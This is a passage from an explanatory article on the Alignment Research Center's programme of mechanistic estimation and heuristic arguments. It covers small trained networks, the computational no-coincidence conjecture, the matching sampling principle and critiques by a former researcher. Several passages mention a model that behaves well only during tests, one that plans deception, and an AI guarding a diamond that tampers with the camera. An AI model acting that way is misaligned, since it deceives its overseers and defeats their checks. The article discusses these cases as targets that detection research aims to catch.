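- Whether each of four particular weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size costs 4 bits.
- Which of a and b is larger in each of four regions costs 4 bits.
- The near equality of a and b in two regions costs 11 bits each, or 22 in total.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, so it regards the network as fully understood, but nobody measured the selection separately. The comparison with sampling is clearer, since the explanation took only a handful of operations and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

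Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. The next network that ARC studied has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less understand this network, but are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used what they learned to choose weights by hand, and the resulting network was right 99.99% of the time.

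Researchers got stuck trying to explain a network with 432 weights that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The network keeps 16 running values, and they worked out what five of them do. One is close to the largest number so far, not counting the latest. The others track the largest number when one recent entry is left out. This helps find the second-largest number because, for example, if 9 is left out of the list 5, 9, 7, the largest remaining number is 7. A hand-built network with 22 running values can use this idea to reach 99% accuracy.

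But most of the other 11 values are connected in more complicated ways, and the researchers could not match them to parts of the hand-built version. They also had no good way to handle the errors in their approximations, a problem similar to the one Gross and colleagues met with proofs. So they could describe some of what the network does but could not use that description to estimate its accuracy adequately.

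Outside researchers have since found simple formulas that closely fit several of the same network's running values. This alone doesn't meet ARC's standard, because they got the formulas by observing the network as it ran, and a mechanistic estimate has to derive such relationships from the weights.

ARC says that "mechanistic estimate" means essentially the same as "heuristic argument", with more emphasis on the resulting number. The analyses of these networks use algebra, geometry and ordinary mathematical induction. Like the analyses of the random networks, they use no definitions or theorems from logical uncertainty research.

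The 432-weight network may be hard to explain because of its shape, and not only because it was trained. It is narrow and applies the same step ten times, so it resembles a network with ten layers of width 16. Cumulant propagation does badly on random networks of about that shape too, although it works well on random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. Some methods of this kind have worked on trained networks. Wu and colleagues report that Kirsten Fischer and others used covariance propagation in 2022 to train small networks, including some that recognise handwritten digits. That work tracked only means and covariances, and estimating them well enough to train a network is easier than explaining a network that somebody else has trained.

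ARC has offered the 432-weight network as a public challenge. Entrants must estimate its accuracy from its weights and do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Since an estimate for a single network could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies. ARC would consider success on most of its larger models, including this one, a major research breakthrough.

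## Does every network behaviour have an explanation that can be found?

ARC's researchers got stuck trying to explain a network with 432 weights. They may have missed the explanation, or there may be none much shorter than a list of the network's outputs. In their programme, they assume that a much shorter explanation exists, because they think that surprising facts about computations are true for a reason. They have tried several times since 2022 to state this belief precisely.

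### Could a mathematical truth be a coincidence?

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues asked whether twin primes could stop appearing beyond some point for no reason, or whether there would have to be a heuristic argument for it that everyone had overlooked.

The question can be made precise by having a sceptic and a supporter of a statement submit arguments to a heuristic estimator. The sceptic goes first and pushes the estimated probability as low as possible. The supporter then adds arguments to raise it. Christiano and colleagues call the statement heuristically plausible if there is some fixed probability above zero to which the supporter can always raise the estimate, whatever the sceptic has submitted. They call an estimator sound if every true statement is heuristically plausible.

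This requirement is stronger than it sounds when the statement is a general law. Suppose a law covers every whole number from 2 upwards, and the best available argument gives it a 1/n chance of failing at n, independently of the other cases. Its chance of holding up to N is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (N−1)/N = 1/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. If the chance of failure is 1/n² instead, the law holds for every n with probability 1/2. So if the law is true, a sound estimator needs a further argument that failures are much rarer than 1/n. Christiano and colleagues doubted that anyone could prove an interesting estimator sound, since the proof would have to rule out every law that holds by pure luck.

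A logical inductor meets the requirement trivially because of non-dogmatism. True axioms never refute a true sentence, so the probability the inductor assigns to it can't fall to zero. If there were no twin primes above some huge number, the probability of that claim would stay above zero forever, even if nothing about the primes explained it. Christiano and colleagues wanted a version of the requirement that couldn't be met this way.

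An estimator can be sound for other uninteresting reasons. One that always follows the longest argument is sound because the supporter speaks last. One that accepts track records is sound because a true law has endless confirmations. An estimator could also reserve some probability for structure that nobody has noticed, even if none exists. For these reasons, Christiano and colleagues cared about soundness only in deductive estimators that also have the other properties they wanted.

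They also asked how far above zero the estimate of a true statement should stay. If k bits are random, one of the 2ᵏ possible descriptions of them is true, and nobody can give it a probability better than 2⁻ᵏ. But there are at most 2ᵏ sentences of k bits. If a well-calibrated estimator gave each of them less than a thousandth of 2⁻ᵏ, we would expect fewer than one in a thousand such collections to contain a true sentence. They therefore proposed that the estimate for a true sentence of k bits should stay above a small constant times 2⁻ᵏ.

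But this threshold doesn't rule out the escape. In Demski's method of building theories at random, a program that prints a given sentence needs to be only slightly longer than the sentence. The method therefore gives every sentence that the axioms don't refute a probability of at least a small constant times 2⁻ᵏ, even if there is no reason to think it true.

Self-reference limits what an estimator can achieve, but it doesn't seem to rule out soundness. The sentence "after all arguments, the estimate of this sentence is below 1" illustrates the limit. If the estimate ended at 1, the sentence would be false, and its true negation would have an estimate of 0. A sound estimator can't give a true sentence an estimate of 0, so the estimate stays below 1 and the sentence is true. No sound estimator can therefore become certain of every truth. If the sentence ends with "is 0" instead, an estimator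 that stays at 1/2 makes it false but remains sound, because the true negation also has an estimate of 1/2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no self-referential sentence that makes soundness impossible.

Christiano and colleagues drew their evidence for the underlying belief from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Below 100, the count is 13 to 11. Mathematicians now have a heuristic explanation. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so if prime powers are split evenly between the two remainders, the primes must leave a remainder of 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues thought mathematicians had found adequate explanations for a significant majority of well-studied regularities like this one, even where proofs were missing. But this is probably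 a biased sample, because mathematicians choose to study patterns that look worth the effort.

### A conjecture about random circuits

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Neyman wrote in 2025, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, under which an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Suppose 11% of the first million digits of pi were 3s. We would expect about 100,000 of them, give or take 300, so an excess of 10,000 would be extraordinary. Someone reasoning inductively would expect more 3s to follow. Gowers's principle implies only that the excess has a reason, and that reason might apply only to the early digits.

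Neyman's version replaces "mathematics" with reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes in and returns 3n bits. The coincidence, which he calls P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 20, the circuit takes 60 bits, and about a trillion (2⁴⁰) inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has about a one in a million (2⁻²⁰) chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we should expect about a million matches. The chance of no matches is roughly e to the power of minus one million, or about one in 2¹˒⁵⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰. Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates each, where each gate has three inputs and three outputs. There are fewer than 2²⁴⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ such circuits for n = 20, so we wouldn't expect even one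 of them to have property P by luck. Some do have it because of their structure, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that a fast program V can check explanations of this structure. V reads a circuit and a string of advice, and accepts or rejects. It has to meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is some advice of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of the circuit) that makes V accept.
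- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The conjecture is much weaker with 99% than it would be with 100%. If V could never make a mistake, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think that is false. With 99%, V only has to detect that a circuit has some structure that might give it property P. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the expected number of different matches is about 1, and the chance of none is about 37%. V has to accept such a circuit when the advice identifies this structure, even though most circuits of this kind lack the property.

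In an online discussion of the conjecture, Hilton said that the principle applies only when coincidences happen much more often than expected by chance. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that ought to occur 1% of the time, there are about a thousand such possibilities, and about ten of them will occur without needing an explanation. He was replying to a reader who argued, following Stephen Wolfram, that most facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. An arbitrary program that stops after exactly 100 steps isn't a counterexample to the principle, because some programs were bound to stop then.

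The conjecture went through several versions. ARC first tried one about counting triangles in random graphs, which was true but too simple to be interesting. Another version used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, where the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. This failed partly because deep random circuits of this kind often ignore their inputs, so always getting a 1 is not very surprising. V could also run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if it got a 1 every time, without any explanation. Giving the circuit n output bits and asking why it never outputs all zeros solved the sampling problem, since a few tests would rarely find such an output even if one existed. But these circuits still didn't behave like random functions, so Neyman's version uses reversible ones, which probably do.

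There is little evidence either way. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small reversible circuits with property P, the reason they had it was obvious at a glance, but structure is easiest to see in small circuits. ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. If it is true, ARC expects that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because a proof would have to rule out that any circuit has the property by chance.

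Another post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, in which V accepts fewer random circuits by mistake. This could be a problem for ARC, because there are only finitely many circuits of a given size, so if V's error rate could be made low enough efficiently, V would make no errors. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP. An ARC researcher replied that this seemed unlikely, but had not yet considered how plausible the extra assumption was.

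Even a proof of the conjecture would not give ARC everything it wants. V might accept advice that nobody would recognise as an explanation, and the conjecture doesn't include a method for finding the advice.

### Random networks as a baseline

A similar conjecture about neural networks would need to specify what a network with no structure looks like. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proves that, for a natural choice of settings, a wide random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero over a standard Gaussian input.

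ReLU fails this test because its average is about 0.4. Two inputs at right angles to each other produce uncorrelated values in the first layer. ReLU makes all these values positive or zero, so the values for the two inputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, in the next layer and about 0.49 one layer later. In a deep ReLU network, very different inputs therefore give similar outputs. It would be no surprise if all the outputs agreed, which is much the same problem as with ARC's early circuits. Subtracting 0.4 from ReLU would solve the problem, but using a linear function with an average of zero would not, because it preserves the inputs' original similarity.

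### The matching sampling principle

During 2025 ARC moved to a claim that is easier to test, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. *Low probability estimation* presents it as a conjecture about any quantity that sampling can estimate.

Knowing a program's structure can save a great deal of computation. ARC imagines a program that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. Suppose each holds on one input in a million, and we know from the program's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, whereas detecting a catastrophe directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

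The first version of the principle was that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the list of its weights, that lets an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling. If the estimator has as much time as N runs of the network would take, its squared error should be no more than the variance of the network's output divided by N, which is the expected squared error from averaging N random samples. The estimator also has to be mechanistic.

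This version was flawed because the explanation could state the network's average output and the estimator could copy it. ARC therefore gave the network a second input, c, called the context. The explanation is fixed before c is chosen at random, and the estimator then has to estimate the average output for that c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, too many for the explanation to list. The estimator only has to match sampling on average over c, because some contexts could have complicated structure of their own. For example, c might be a program that the network runs.

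ARC also explains why it asks the estimator only to match sampling. Suppose a circuit's output depends on just 10 of its input bits and otherwise looks random, so there are 1,024 cases to check, and the estimator has time for 512 of them. It can count those exactly and guess 1/2 for the rest, which gives a typical squared error of about 1/8,192, compared with about 1/2,048 from sampling 512 random inputs. The estimator is better by only a factor of four because there is no more structure to use. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even in cases like this will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure.

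The principle would also extend to more sophisticated sampling methods. Such a method is itself a program that takes random bits and returns an estimate, so we can treat the program as the network and apply the principle to it. The mechanistic estimate then has to be at least as accurate as the sampling method's estimate, in about the same time.

This is still not a complete mathematical statement, because ARC cannot define "mechanistic". Mike Winer, writing for ARC in 2026, describes it as never assuming that behaviour we haven't seen resembles behaviour we have seen. The rule covers the network, its parts, and anything calculated from them. An estimator may examine randomly chosen parts, as long as the results are not used to infer anything about the other parts.

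ARC has met this standard on several problems where everything is random, so no explanation is needed. One is to estimate the chance that a random point in n dimensions lies on the positive side of each of k random planes through the origin. ARC's method adds one plane at a time and replaces the result at each step with the closest polynomial of limited degree, which keeps the calculation short. Similar methods work for random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s. ARC has since described a more general approach to products of random functions.

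Trained networks are different because details these methods ignore can become important during training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that extra advice about such details might be enough. ARC tried this on networks with two layers of weights, where training changes only the second. The advice lists coefficients of a polynomial that closely approximates the network, and ARC thinks a program could learn them while the network trains. But ARC had not found an efficient way to turn the coefficients into an estimate in every case it wanted to cover. This setting is also much narrower than that of a modern language model.

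### Finding an explanation during training

Knowing that an explanation exists would not help much if nobody could find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle. For every training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that takes about as long, uses the same random choices, and produces the explanation as the network learns. This would roughly double the compute needed for training.

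Winer uses cryptography to argue for watching a network's training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were obfuscated this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, but an observer who had seen the structure develop might still be able to describe it. This seems a good reason to doubt that the weights alone are always enough to find an explanation, though nobody has shown that ordinary training hides structure this well.

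The estimator can't always check the explanation it is given. Suppose the training procedure tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one with the strangest average output. The explaining procedure has access to this search, so its explanation can include the claim that the network is an unlucky choice, but it has no short way to prove the claim. ARC accepts that the estimator may have to use it unchecked. This differs from the circuit conjecture, in which V has to reject any advice about nearly all random circuits.

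ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression. If a network has structure that would mislead an estimator, understanding that structure should allow a shorter description of the network. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed can recreate the whole network, but running it takes a huge amount of computation. He suggests useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls these ideas half-baked and says ARC doesn't have a single non-trivial problem of this type that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be a bad sign.

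### Can the weights explain facts about the world?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. In 2025 he wrote a series of posts about the obstacles, which ARC announced on its website. He found it at least somewhat plausible that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation, but named some awkward cases.

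The hardest case is probably the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians expect that one exists for every size divisible by four, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. The obvious heuristic assumes that each pair of rows meets the condition independently. This makes the expected number of such matrices with 100 rows about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, yet mathematicians know how to build one. Matolcsi concluded that ARC was committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found.

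Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network learns from data. When a language model reads "Barack", it predicts "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and no analysis of the weights could derive this. An explanation of the model therefore has to take some regularities in the data as given. But if it can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it would be useless for detecting a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide what an explanation may take as given.

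One of his former colleagues first replied that a theory of heuristic arguments for networks could be valuable even if it avoided this problem, but later agreed that no realistic use could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. One possible way to avoid the problem is to have another neural network generate the inputs from random numbers, which turns every question about the model into a mathematical one. But that network would have learned from real data too, so its behaviour would need the same kind of explanation.

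Christiano gave a different answer in 2026. He said ARC no longer expects to treat some purely logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as regularities that need no explanation. If a model is much less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, ARC now wants to derive the size of the drop from the weights, more accurately than by playing out the games. The only facts it can take as given are those about where the data come from. Christiano also prefers the simplest such facts that are sufficient. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for simple facts about the data wouldn't adopt it.

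This answers the objection in principle, and Winer gives a similar argument. Nobody can work out from first principles how many people will ask a chatbot for help with homework, so we have to learn it from data. He argues that this is safer than learning about the model from its outputs, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped the world that way.

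A simple case shows how the two kinds of reasoning could work together. Suppose a program squares each input, and we want its average output when the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean. We could square T observed inputs and average the results. Or we could use the same inputs only to estimate the mean, then square that estimate and add 1. If the true mean is 1, the squared error is about 6/T with the first method and 4/T with the second. But we knew almost everything about these inputs in advance, which is not true of the text given to a language model. Christiano said that this part of the problem had received less attention, and Winer said that ARC had spent very little time on it.

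### What should an explanation leave out?

Matolcsi also worried about how a program looking for explanations would choose what to work on. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program that gets credit for deeper explanations might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception. He thought the program would have to limit itself to explanations the model itself has learned, but he wasn't sure this made sense.

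Another participant in the discussion compared the problem with ordinary training, in which a model memorizes some facts and derives others from general rules without being told which is which. The reply was that training only has to produce good predictions. An explanation also has to reveal scheming reliably, even when doing so doesn't make the explanation simpler, and nobody knows how to set up a search for such an explanation.

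Christiano thinks ARC has since removed most of this problem. Its researchers used to look for an explanation of one particular fact about a model, but they now want a single explanation, roughly as large as the model, that helps with any typical question about it. The explanation can leave out unimportant details because the estimator can work them out when needed by spending more time. A very specific question might need some extra advice. The problem of priorities remains for facts about the world, where Christiano proposes to learn whatever is needed to predict how well the model does in training. This plan is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but ARC has not yet shown that it works on a trained network of any size.

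Some models also depend on things outside themselves, such as a calculator, the internet or other people. Christiano would include simple facts about these in the explanation, for instance that the calculator gives correct answers. Matolcsi pointed out that doing the same with agents is dangerous. People reasonably expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. But suppose an AI system is guarding a diamond. "The system is competent and wants the camera to show the diamond" would be just as true if it had tampered with the camera. The same problem arises with any people it hires or AI systems it builds to do the work. Christiano agreed that ARC's methods can't guarantee that an aligned system will build aligned successors. He hopes to give such a system the same techniques he would give human researchers.

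A more practical objection is that developers may not train each model from scratch. If a company was still adapting a model from years earlier when ARC finished its method, nobody would have watched the original training. Matolcsi thought this could be fatal and that ARC might have to ask the company to start again. Winer's argument about obfuscation strengthens this objection.

Matolcsi gave the full plan about a 0% chance of success, and said his colleagues usually gave it 10% to 20%. He thought something useful might still come out of the work, and said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several small networks trained on different tasks.

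### ARC's position in 2026

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes its plan as a combination of two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. If so, the kind of search that produces a network could also produce its explanation. He sees some support for the second bet in the history of mathematics, but considers it less than 50% likely.

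Most of ARC's arguments concern the first bet. Gowers's principle, the circuit conjecture and the history of heuristic arguments suggest that explanations exist. The main evidence that people can find them with reasonable effort comes from problems that mathematicians solved by hand, which were far smaller than a modern network. The 432-weight network suggests that explanations may be hard to find even for a small network that was easy to train.

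Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. To reach them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and regards ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%.

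The plan has also narrowed. According to Winer, work on mechanistic anomaly detection is now mostly on hold. He says nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work. ARC is concentrating instead on why models perform well at all.

Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which would be in 2027.
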